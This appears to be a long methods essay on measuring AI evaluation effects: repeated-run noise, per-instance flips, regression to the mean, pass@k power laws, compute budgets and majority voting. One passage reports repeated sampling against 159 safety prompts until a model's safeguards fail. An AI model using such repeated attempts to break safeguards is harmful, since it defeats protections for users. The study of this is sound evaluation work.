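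Xu and colleagues then drew 128 samples per problem in each evaluation and used the share of right answers as the problem's solve rate. A problem had to reach a solve rate of at least 0.59 to count as newly solved and fall below 0.41 to count as lost. In the null comparison, the changes fell to one loss and no gains. Among 1,163 problems chosen because the model solved them about half the time, 18.9% seemed to change when judged by single answers and 0.8% when judged by solve rates.

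Some of the single-answer verdicts were badly wrong. One number theory problem counted as lost even though its solve rate was 0.898 both times. An algebra problem counted as gained, but its solve rate fell from 0.133 to 0.023. The comparison is slightly unfair to greedy decoding because Xu and colleagues drew the 128 samples at a temperature of 0.8, which adds randomness that greedy decoding doesn't have. Still, a greedy answer that changes between identical evaluations is an unreliable verdict.

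Much of the variation came from batching. A server handles many requests at once, and the size of the batch can alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Xu and colleagues ran the 200 problems twice with 64 requests in progress at a time, and 16 verdicts changed between the runs. When they ran the problems twice with one request at a time, only 4 (2%) changed. Those remaining changes may come from other customers' requests on the same hosted service, which the evaluator can't control.

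### Thresholds and exact tests

Requiring a larger change before counting it is an obvious fix that can go wrong, as Xu and colleagues show. Their statistic counts a problem as new territory if the original model failed on all 128 samples and the trained model succeeded at least once. When the untrained model was sampled again on problems from AIME, an American maths competition, it solved 7 of the 25 it had previously failed, each exactly once in 128 samples. Requiring two right answers would have removed all seven and made the chance baseline appear to be zero.

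That zero was luck. Across all 110 ordered pairs of the study's eleven independent evaluations of the untrained model, the two-success rule gave a null of 5.8%, with 13.6% for the worst pair. The null came close to zero only with a threshold of five successes. On MATH-500, the two-success null was 12.8%. These nulls are well above zero because a problem with a true success probability of 1% has a 28% chance of no successes in 128 samples and a 37% chance of two or more. It therefore has about a one in ten chance of failing completely in one evaluation and then passing the two-success threshold in the next.

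Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a separate test for each problem. They pooled the eleven baseline evaluations, which gave 1,408 samples per AIME problem, and used Fisher's exact test to compare each problem's later success count with its pooled baseline. The test gives the probability of a later count at least as high as the one observed if both sets of samples shared one success probability. Testing 60 problems at the 5% level could produce up to three false alarms on average when nothing has changed, so they also controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged problems.

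The test flagged nothing in any of the eleven cases when each baseline evaluation was held out in turn and treated as the "after" measurement. It could still detect real changes, flagging 36 of the 60 AIME problems as improved after the model learned from a stronger teacher's solutions.

The null also has to match the design of the comparison and be estimated from enough repeated evaluations. When Xu and colleagues used only four baseline evaluations, the estimated null for the two-success rule ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. They needed nine to get consistently within two percentage points of the full estimate.

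Per-instance harm can still be real. On the 1,163 problems with near-even odds of being solved, one form of self-training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but 106 problems went from solved to unsolved. Only eight typically did so in a matched comparison of the untrained model with itself. In 58 of the 106 cases, the solve rate changed by more than 0.234, the largest change for any problem in twenty comparisons of the untrained model with itself. Most of the 106 losses were therefore real, but the problems were chosen to be easy to tip between solved and unsolved, so this rate doesn't show how often ordinary problems are harmed.

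The study concerns training, but its null comes from repeating the evaluation on an unchanged system, so the same method works for inference-time interventions. An evaluator can run the baseline twice through the whole pipeline and calculate every statistic as if the second run were the intervention. The noise may differ between conditions, though. Majority voting over many samples usually makes answers steadier, while a higher sampling temperature makes them less steady. A null from two baseline runs can then overstate or understate the noise in the real comparison, so it is safer to repeat the intervention as well.

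### Repeats in retrieval and coding agents

In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) tested an inference-time change to a system that answers questions using documents it retrieves from a collection of web pages. They expanded the collection from one part to seven and kept the model and prompt the same. For each of 400 questions, they collected two answers with the small collection and two with the large one. An AI judge that didn't know which collection each answer came from decided whether answers agreed in meaning.

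Answers disagreed 21.1% of the time between different collections and 10.9% of the time between repeated runs with the same collection, so about half of the apparent change was prediction noise. Ning and Li subtract the second rate from the first to get an excess of 10.25 points. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, partly because gains and losses cancelled and partly because a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect it. The correction matters even more with a cruder measure that requires answers to match word for word after minor normalisation. By that measure, 81.2% of answers differed between collections and 74.8% differed between repeats with the same collection.

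This method needs at least two answers per condition, since a single answer can't show how often a system's answers differ between runs under the same condition. Ning and Li also counted "stable flips", questions on which both answers agreed within each condition but differed between conditions, and found 40 among the 400 questions. In one, the system identified a ship as the Devastator both times with the small collection and as the Executor both times with the large one.

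Noise can also produce stable flips. A question with two equally likely answers will show a stable flip an eighth of the time even if nothing changes. But if the collection had no effect, the expected share of questions with stable flips would be at most a quarter of the rate at which repeats disagree. At a disagreement rate of 10.9%, that limit is about 11 questions in 400. Most of the 40 stable flips are therefore probably real, although we can't tell which from four answers per question. The effect was smaller on a second benchmark, TriviaQA, with five stable flips in 200 questions.

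Agents that use tools have further sources of noise. Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, tested an intervention that inspects a web application after a coding agent's first attempt fails and gives the agent feedback for a second attempt. They compared first attempts with and without the intervention, which they treated as equivalent because the agent had not received any feedback. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between passing and failing. With another coding model, 104 of 820 tasks flipped. Judging from the logs, the causes were outside the language model, such as a test server that was slow to start, a command that timed out or a directory listing in a different order.

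These flips were not independent. The benchmark arranges tasks in sequences of 20 and skips the rest of a sequence once the agent has failed a task twice, so one unlucky failure can keep the agent from attempting many later tasks. The control is also imperfect, because feedback that turns an early failure into a pass lets the agent make first attempts at later tasks. Some of the best evidence of noise comes from projects on which Yang and colleagues had switched the feedback off. On one of these, the agent went from passing half the tasks to passing none.

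Yang and colleagues estimate that noise alone can move the overall pass rate by 6 points in either direction. The pass rate was 1.5 points higher with the intervention, so a single run per condition on this benchmark was too noisy to establish even the aggregate effect.

### Drug responders

Medical researchers often divide the patients in a trial into those who responded to a drug and those who didn't, then look for a gene or other trait that explains the difference. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, objects that they often don't first check whether the same patients respond again, since a patient who improved once may not improve the next time. He gives the example of a trial in which 71 patients each took two doses of a drug.

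| | Responded to lower dose | Did not respond to lower dose |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to higher dose | 20 | 14 |
| Did not respond to higher dose | 8 | 29 |

The eight patients who responded only to the lower dose are hard to explain if response is a fixed trait, since a higher dose should work at least as well. Senn concludes that response most likely varied from occasion to occasion. If so, the same variation probably accounts for some of the 14 patients who responded only to the higher dose. If the trial had compared two different drugs, researchers could easily have concluded from the same table that 14 patients were suited to one drug and eight to the other.

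As with the table of corrected and corrupted answers, it is easy to mistake a single flip for a real effect of the intervention. If a developer trains a classifier on single flips to predict which instances an intervention will help, the training labels are partly noise.

Senn also describes a headache trial in which 60% of patients are free of pain two hours after taking paracetamol, compared with 50% on placebo. The result would be the same whether paracetamol worked for everyone 60% of the time or for 60% of people every time. Choosing patients for the drug would be useful only in the second case, but the two cases can't be distinguished by treating each patient once.

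Cutoffs make this problem worse. Senn's essay *Responder despondency* uses the example of asthma, where a 15% improvement in a breathing test may count as a response. A patient at 14% and another at 16% could easily change places if a doctor measured them again. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* adds that a trivially small effect can push borderline patients over such a cutoff and raise the number of "responders". The same can happen when an intervention slightly raises a graded score and the evaluator reports only whether each instance passed.

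Senn's remedy is to give each patient each treatment more than once. *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on psychiatry and chronic pain, points out that such trials are rare because they are long, expensive and sometimes unethical, and because the effects of one treatment must wear off before the next begins. AI evaluators usually face only the expense. Senn's argument therefore gives them a reason to run the system more times on each instance, and a reason to avoid per-instance claims only if they can't afford the extra runs.

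### The reliable change index

Clinical psychologists have a standard method for deciding whether one patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. The reliable change index divides the change by its standard error and treats values beyond 1.96 in either direction as reliable. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied it to language models, with questions in place of patients:

$$\mathrm{RCI}_i=\frac{\hat q_i-\hat p_i}{S_{\text{diff}}} .$$

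Here $\hat p_i$ and $\hat q_i$ are the shares of correct answers to question $i$ from the old and new versions of a model, and $S_{\text{diff}}$ is the standard error of the difference. Cacioli took ten samples per question on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. By this index, accuracy improved reliably on 15.3% of questions and fell reliably on 12.7%.

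Cacioli also compared the index with single greedy answers for an update of Llama 3. Of 329 questions that flipped under greedy scoring, 83 (25%) had no reliable change. Of 425 questions with a reliable change, 179 (42%) didn't flip. Scoring single answers therefore seems to miss real changes as well as produce false ones.

These numbers are rough, because the index used one standard error for every question. More than half the questions were always right or always wrong in both versions, which lowered the shared standard error so much that a change of two right answers in ten counted as reliable. For a question with an even chance of a right answer in both versions, a difference that large arises by chance about half the time. Cacioli acknowledges that the noise differs between questions and suggests a model that allows for it.

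The paper's Llama counts are also inconsistent. It reports 426 reliably changed questions in one place, but the improved and worsened questions it reports elsewhere add up to 591. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see what chance would produce. This seems to have swapped gains and losses without altering how many questions changed, so it can't replace running one version twice. Scaling each change by its noise is sound, but a separate exact test for each question works better.

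### Choosing hard instances

Developers often want to know whether an intervention helps on hard instances. Counting how many of the baseline's failures the intervention solves can overstate its benefit, because some of those failures were bad luck and the group would do better on a second run even without the intervention. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose the baseline has a 50% chance of solving each problem and the evaluator runs it four times on each. It will solve about 31% of the problems at most once. Its average score on these problems in those runs is 0.2, so they look hard. An intervention with no effect will average 0.5 on them, an apparent gain of 30 points. The problems that the baseline solved at least three times will show an apparent loss of the same size.

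Senn gives a medical version. A patient enters a trial because her blood pressure is above 130/90, and after treatment it is 120/80. The drug may have worked, or her usual pressure may be 125/85 and it may have been higher than usual on the first day and lower on the second.

Cacioli's results show the expected pattern. Among Llama questions that the old version rarely got right, 163 improved reliably and none got worse. Among those it nearly always got right, none improved and 105 got worse. Cacioli used the same ten samples to sort the questions and as the baseline for measuring change, so regression to the mean must explain part of this. Accuracy near zero also has little room to fall, and accuracy near 100% has little room to rise. Cacioli argues that regression alone wouldn't make the two model families get worse in different subjects, physics for Llama and law for Qwen. It could to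 some extent, if the old versions had been lucky in different subjects, but the argument is still somewhat persuasive.

The remedy is to choose the instances with one set of baseline runs and measure the effect with another. Xu and colleagues did this when they built their set of problems that the model solves about half the time. They first ran the model eight times on each of 10,999 problems and kept 1,163 with middling solve rates. They then discarded those runs and measured the baseline again with 128 new samples per problem. The average solve rate moved from 0.522 to 0.552, but this shift did not affect the comparison because it used only the new baseline. An evaluator who already has ten baseline runs per instance can use five to choose and five to measure, without any extra runs. The same precaution applies to any list of the instances an intervention harmed most, since the worst cases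 in one comparison usually look milder in the next.

### How many repeats

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. Measuring how much effects vary across a test set takes only two runs per condition if there are many instances. For each instance, the evaluator computes the difference between intervention and baseline twice, from separate runs, and multiplies the two differences. Because their noise is independent, the product has expected value $d_i^2$. The average product over all instances, minus $D^2$, estimates the variance of the effects. This estimate should be close to 0.14 for the mixed pattern and close to zero for the even pattern. With 500 instances, its standard error is about 0.02, small enough to distinguish the two patterns.

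Identifying which instances got better or worse takes far more runs. The table gives the approximate number of runs per condition needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change from a success probability of 0.5. The last column corrects for testing 200 instances at once by dividing the 5% significance level by 200. False-discovery control is less strict than this correction when many of the effects are real.

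| Success probability with the intervention | Runs per condition, one instance chosen in advance | Runs per condition, 200 instances tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 385 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 235 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 92 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 43 |

Complete reversals take far fewer runs to establish. If the baseline succeeds on all four runs and the intervention fails on all four, Fisher's test gives a probability of 1 in 70 for a result that extreme in that direction. To remain significant after the correction for 200 instances, the pattern has to hold for eight runs in each condition.

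Cacioli suggests that three samples per question are enough because they give a reliability of 0.90. That figure measures how consistently the samples rank questions by difficulty, and consistent ranking is easy when the model always answers many of the questions correctly and always answers many others incorrectly. But for a single question that the model answers correctly half the time, the standard error of a success rate estimated from three samples is 0.29.

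Comparing two interventions by the number of instances they harm also requires many instances, because only those that change provide information. Xu and colleagues observed 24 changes in a pilot with 112 problems, but they needed about 249 changes per method to compare two methods.

Evaluators can save runs by working in two stages. They run every instance a few times, pick out those that seem to have changed, and then use most of the budget for fresh runs of those instances in both conditions. This will miss some real changes that the first stage doesn't show, but evaluators will have enough evidence for the changes they report.

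Repeated runs cost little for short problems and small models. Xu and colleagues spent $27 on the control for the MATH-500 comparison. For an agent that works for hours on each task, dozens of runs per task may be impractical. Two or three runs can still show how much the effects vary, or give the average effect on a kind of task named in advance, but they can't reliably identify which particular tasks the intervention made worse.

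## Repeated sampling and the hardest problems

A system that can attempt each problem many times may solve far more problems than its single-attempt success rate suggests. If a checker recognises right answers, one success is enough, so evaluators report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. Without a checker, the system has the harder task of also choosing among its attempts. The average pass@k over a test set can follow a curve that no single problem follows, because as $k$ grows, a shrinking group of very hard problems determines the curve's shape.

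### One problem and a whole test set

If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. Independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so for one problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

The failure rate falls exponentially because each attempt multiplies it by $1-p$. At $p=0.1$, the failure rate is 35% after ten attempts and about 0.003% after 100.

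For a test set, the failure rate is the average of the problems' separate failure rates:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\operatorname{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big] .$$

Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting the average success probability into the one-problem formula overstates pass@k for two or more attempts, unless every problem has the same success probability. The error can be very large. All four test sets below have an average success probability of 0.1.

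| Success probabilities in the test set | Unsolved after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.1 | 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.15 | 90% | 36.5% | 0.06% | Almost 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 0.2 | 90% | 41.6% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Crowded towards 0 | 90% | 54.7% | 20.2% | 6.5% |

The third row comes from a short integral:

$$\operatorname{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]=\frac{1}{0.2}\int_0^{0.2}(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1-0.8^{\,k+1}}{0.2\,(k+1)}\approx\frac{5}{k} .$$

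Ten times as many attempts therefore leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. This is a power law: the unsolved share is proportional to a fixed power of $k$ (here $k^{-1}$). Yet for each problem with a nonzero success probability, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail falls exponentially with $k$. After 100 attempts, 87% of the unsolved problems come from the hardest tenth of the test set, those with $p$ below 0.02. After 1,000 attempts, almost the same proportion come from the hardest hundredth. The unsolved share falls slowly because the problems that remain are increasingly hard as $k$ grows.

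Variation in difficulty alone doesn't produce this pattern. The problems in the second row vary in difficulty, but none has a success probability near zero, and the unsolved share still falls exponentially.

### Deriving the power law

The last row of the table uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. The parameter $\alpha$ controls what happens near zero. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the density rises without limit as $p$ approaches zero. If it is above 1, the density falls to zero there. Averaging the failure rate over this distribution gives

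$$\operatorname{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]=\frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta+k-1}\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} .$$

Here $B(\alpha,\beta)=\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)/\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Substituting, and using the standard approximation $\Gamma(\beta+k)/\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)\approx k^{-\alpha}$ for large $k$, gives

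$$\operatorname{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha} .$$

The table's last row has $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=4.5$, so cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many attempts.

The result also has an intuitive explanation. After $k$ attempts, the system has probably solved a problem with $p$ well above $1/k$ but not one with $p$ well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with $p$ below $1/k$. If the density of $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$, that share is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$.

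Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove that this holds beyond the Beta distribution. By their sufficiency theorem, if a distribution's density near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ for some positive $b$, the average failure rate falls as $k^{-b}$ once $k$ is large, whatever the distribution looks like elsewhere. Meir and colleagues also derive this result. By the necessity theorem, if the average failure rate falls as $k^{-b}$, the density near zero must have that form. This theorem requires the density to be well behaved near zero, and it rules out any group of problems with a success probability of exactly zero.

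Both theorems assume a continuous distribution of difficulty, but a real test set has a finite number of problems and therefore a hardest one. With enough attempts, the average failure rate across the test set will either fall exponentially, at the rate of the hardest problem, or level off because the model cannot solve some problems at all. A power law can therefore hold on a real test set only over a limited range of attempts.

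### 128 maths problems and 159 safety prompts

Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to explain a pattern that two research teams had reported in 2024. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per problem from the Pythia models, a family of small open models. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts. When failures are rare, this quantity nearly equals the failure rate. For the largest model, the fitted curve rises from about 2% success at one attempt to 87% at 10,000. Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern for several commercial models on 159 prompts from a safety benchmark, where a "success" meant that the model's safeguards had failed.

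The fitted exponents ranged from 0.19 to 0.37 on the maths problems and from 0.26 to 0.49 on the safety prompts. If these are the exponents in the theorems, success probabilities must cluster near zero, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that they did. But the theorems describe behaviour once failures are rare, and the fitted curve for the smallest Pythia model reaches a success rate of only 26% at 10,000 attempts. That model's exponent is therefore better read as a description of the measured range.

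Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted each problem separately and found that its failure rate fell exponentially. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because of how they estimated pass@k. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a problem succeed, the standard unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} ,$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain at least one success. The estimate uses only the number of successes, so it gives a nearly exponential curve for any problem as long as $k$ is much smaller than $n$. The distribution of success rates across problems is the more informative evidence.

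The one exception was Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, for which the average fell faster than any power law on the safety prompts. Every prompt produced at least one success within 10,000 attempts, so there was no group of prompts with success rates near zero to slow the fall. Unlike on a maths benchmark, a success here means the model's safeguards failed, which happened at least once on every prompt.

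The safety data are also less clean than the maths data. Hughes and colleagues stopped sampling each prompt after its first success and drew attempts in batches of 60, so the attempts were not fully independent. Schaeffer and colleagues think this matters little for their main argument.

### Extrapolating to more attempts

Evaluators often want to predict pass@k for more attempts than they can run. They can't use the unbiased estimate, because it requires at least $k$ attempts per problem. The usual method is to calculate pass@k for small $k$, plot it on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line to larger $k$.

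Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the problems' success rates and calculate pass@k from it. Problems with no successes in $n$ attempts complicate this approach because their estimated success rate is zero. The method assumes only that these problems' success rates lie between 0 and $1/n$, and makes the fitted distribution put the right share of problems in that interval. On synthetic data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line fit's, so it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. On the real data, Schaeffer and colleagues checked only that the two methods gave similar exponents when both used all the samples.

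Some of the same researchers later tested the method on real data, where it did less well. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) predicted pass@k from small samples and compared the predictions with results from 10,000 attempts per problem. The 2025 distributional method consistently underestimated the success rate at large $k$. Straight-line extrapolation was worse and often predicted success rates above 100%.

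Straight-line extrapolations can fail for several reasons, one being that the slope at small $k$ may mostly reflect problems that are solved early. Suppose the unsolved share after $k$ attempts is $0.9/k+0.1/k^{0.25}$. The first term is larger at ten attempts, but at 10,000 the second is over 100 times larger. An evaluator who extrapolated from the first few attempts would expect almost no unsolved problems after 10,000, but about 1% would remain.

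Kazdan and colleagues replace both methods with a Beta distribution fitted directly to the counts of successes and attempts. They also make each new attempt on the problem with the fewest successes, because distinguishing a success probability of 0.25 from one of 0.75 hardly helps predict pass@1,000. Their predictions were the most accurate across the models and datasets they tested. On these data, they couldn't separate the benefit of the sampling rule from that of the better fit, but the rule helped considerably in simulations with a few very hard problems.

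No fitting method can fully overcome the lack of observed successes on some problems. Suppose 5% of problems have no success in 10,000 attempts. A million attempts would solve nearly all of them if each has a success probability of 1 in 100,000, but none if each has a probability of zero. A problem with a success probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 90% chance of showing no success in 10,000 attempts, so the data barely distinguish the two cases. As a rule of thumb, $n$ failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that the success probability $p$ is below about $3/n$.

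A fitted Beta distribution assumes that every problem has some chance of success, so its predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. Bay and Yearick show that the true limit is 100% minus the share of problems that the model can never solve. A forecast of pass@k for k well beyond the sampled range should therefore come with a second forecast that assumes the problems with no successes in the sample stay unsolved.

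Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* raises the same issue for a benchmark of very hard maths problems. (The title refers to models from 2025, which newer ones have overtaken.) The article cites evidence that the share of problems solved at least once grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of runs, which would eventually bring the share to 100%. This happens when the logarithm of $p$, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly across problems. If $p$ ranges from $1/10{,}000$ to $1$ in this way, each tenfold increase in attempts solves roughly another quarter of the problems until few are left. If the benchmark also contained some impossible problems, the curve would have the same shape at first but would level off below 100%.

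### From the slope to a single problem

The exponent $b$ measures how densely problems' success probabilities cluster near zero, not how quickly any particular problem becomes solvable. Suppose a system has failed 100 times on a problem and its developer can pay for another 100 attempts. For the same $b$, those attempts have a 63% chance of solving the problem if its success probability is 0.01 per attempt, but only a 0.01% chance if it is one in a million.

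The slope does help if the developer knows only that the problem came from the test set and that every attempt so far has failed. Under a power law, doubling the number of attempts solves a share $1-2^{-b}$ of the remaining problems, or 29% when $b=0.5$. This share is the same after 1,000 failures as after 100, provided the power law still holds at 1,000. Any further information about the problem, such as whether a similar model has solved it, should change the estimate.

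The dependence on very hard problems also affects comparisons between interventions. Suppose one intervention raises the success probability from 0.5 to 0.9 on half the problems in a test set. It adds 20 points to the average single-attempt score and practically nothing to pass@100, because the system was already almost certain to solve those problems within 100 attempts. Another intervention that raises the success probability from 0 to 0.02 on a tenth of the problems adds only 0.2 points to the single-attempt score but 8.7 points to pass@100.

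### Correlated attempts

The formula for pass@k assumes that, for a given problem, one attempt's failure doesn't make the next more likely to fail. This is reasonable when the model starts from scratch each time with new random sampling, but less so when attempts share a plan, a partly written answer or a memory of earlier attempts.

Suppose a system begins each session by choosing one of two strategies at random. On a certain problem, the first strategy succeeds on 20% of attempts and the second never works, so the overall success probability is 10%. In a hundred attempts made in separate sessions, the system would almost certainly solve the problem, as the formula predicts. But if all 100 attempts are in one session, it solves the problem only half the time, because half the sessions begin with the second strategy.

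Survey statisticians have a formula for data of this kind. If the correlation between any two attempts is $\rho$, then $k$ attempts are worth

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Bay and Yearick show that this is exact for the precision of an estimated average success rate. *UpSkill* (2026) suggests using it as a rough guide to pass@k as well, and calls the adjustment crude. In the example of the two strategies, $\rho$ is 0.11, so 100 attempts count as 8.3 and the predicted success rate is 58%, when the true rate is 50%. If each session's success probability were instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, the formula would predict 90% when the true rate is 95%. It can therefore err in either direction, because pass@k depends on how many sessions have almost no chance of success, and a single correlation doesn't capture that.

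Two attempts at the same problem tend to have the same outcome because some problems are easy and others are hard. This effect is easily mistaken for correlation between attempts within a problem. Bay and Yearick separate the two and report that dependence within a problem is close to zero in repeated-sampling data. This supports using the one-problem formula for fresh attempts, and it means that differences in difficulty account for the slow average curves.

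Some methods deliberately make attempts dependent on one another to cover more of the model's possible answers. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) presents one such method and notes that the average success rate remains a valid estimate but the standard pass@k estimate does not, so it supplies a replacement for the latter. Kazdan and colleagues exclude another kind of dependence, in which a model learns from its earlier attempts, as when it repairs code after seeing an error message, and much of what AI agents now do is of this kind.

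### Larger compute budgets

An agent that works on a task for hours can use extra computation in one long run as well as in more attempts. Its chance of success then depends on the budget, usually a cap on the tokens it may process. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this cap matters. The table shows averages for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The last two columns compare one long run with ten shorter runs that use the same total number of tokens. The ten runs count as solving a task if any of them succeeds.

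| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Solved by one long run | Solved by ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
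| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

These figures are generous because a run could submit many answers and counted as successful if any was right. The FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems. The small gains in software engineering are partly due to high starting budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

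As with repeated sampling, the average curve is smooth, but individual tasks show a different pattern. AISI found that the computation an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so each increase in budget makes more of the longer tasks solvable. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. On a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million.

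For such a task, the success probability at a budget of 10 million tokens may be zero, in which case no number of attempts of that length will help. The same task can therefore be in the "impossible" group at one budget and solvable at a larger one. Extrapolating pass@k from short runs would not reveal this.

The token cap also changes estimates of progress. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 80% reliability. For the strongest recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend in time horizons across models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

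A run that reaches its token limit may have failed for another reason. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a joint testing exercise (2026), describes a model that reached the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A much higher limit made almost no difference, apparently because the model was using its tokens unproductively. Evaluators need to test a higher limit before attributing failures to the original one.

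McFadyen and colleagues also looked at individual tasks to see how newer models had improved. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of five runs solved it, and found that newer models reached more tasks on every benchmark. This measure can't fully separate new abilities from greater reliability. If an older model solves a task with probability 0.3 and a newer one with probability 0.6, the chance that the task counts as within reach rises from 47% to 91%, even though the older model could already solve it sometimes.

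AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, and describes this analysis as forthcoming. Some of these reversals are probably noise. With five runs per model, the newer one would score lower 38% of the time on a task that both solve half the time.

Whether to use one long run or several short ones depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs overtook one long run at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, this happened only at 23 to 30 million tokens, presumably because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Three of the newest models did better on FrontierMath with one long run than with ten short ones, but this is weak evidence because the comparison used only 12 problems.

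Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, offer a way to find the point at which an agent should start again. They study tasks with graded scores, such as packing shapes efficiently, and rate each budget with Elo, the chess system that converts how often one player beats another into a difference in points. Independent attempts provide an exact reference. If one player keeps the best of $n$ attempts and another the best of $m$, the best of all $n+m$ attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first player wins with probability $n/(n+m)$. Under the Elo formula, this corresponds to a lead of

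$$400\log_{10}(n/m)$$

points. Ten times as many attempts therefore always gain 400 points, whatever the distribution of scores, as long as ties don't occur. Unlike the exponent of a pass@k curve, this slope doesn't depend on how many problems are very hard. But Elo uses only the order of the scores, so a 400-point gain may be a tiny improvement in the solution itself.

Liu and colleagues ran four agents on 14 problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents initially gained more than 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing a session was better than starting a new one. At the largest budgets, all four agents' gains, pooled across problems, had fallen below that rate. On one packing problem, the researchers used the point where gains fell below the rate to divide 100 million tokens among three sessions. This scored 264 Elo points above one long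 session and 355 above ten short ones. The point varied between agents and tasks, so a developer who took it from the pooled results could choose the wrong split for a particular task.

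## Voting, imperfect verifiers and longer reasoning

The pass@k formula assumes that a checker recognises a right answer whenever the system produces one. Many systems lack such a reliable checker and instead take the most common of several answers, use a verifier that makes mistakes, or let the model reason for longer before it answers once. All three methods can raise average accuracy while failing on some instances or lowering accuracy on them.

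### Majority voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each vote is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. An odd number of votes rules out ties. Adding two votes to a total of $2M-1$ can change the winner only if one answer leads by a single vote and both new votes go to the other. The right answer leads by one with probability $\binom{2M-1}{M}p^{M}(1-p)^{M-1}$, and two wrong votes then overturn it with probability $(1-p)^2$. The wrong answer leads by one with probability $\binom{2M-1}{M}p^{M-1}(1-p)^{M}$, and two right votes overturn it with probability $p^2$. If $A_K$ is the accuracy of a vote among $K$ samples, subtracting the losses from the gains gives

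$$A_{2M+1}-A_{2M-1}=\binom{2M-1}{M}\,[p(1-p)]^{M}\,(2p-1) .$$

Only the last factor can be negative, so extra votes raise accuracy when $p$ is above one half and lower it when $p$ is below. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Now take a test set in which 60% of the questions have $p=0.7$ and 40% have $p=0.4$.

| Votes | Accuracy where $p=0.7$ | Accuracy where $p=0.4$ | Average accuracy |
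|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 51 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
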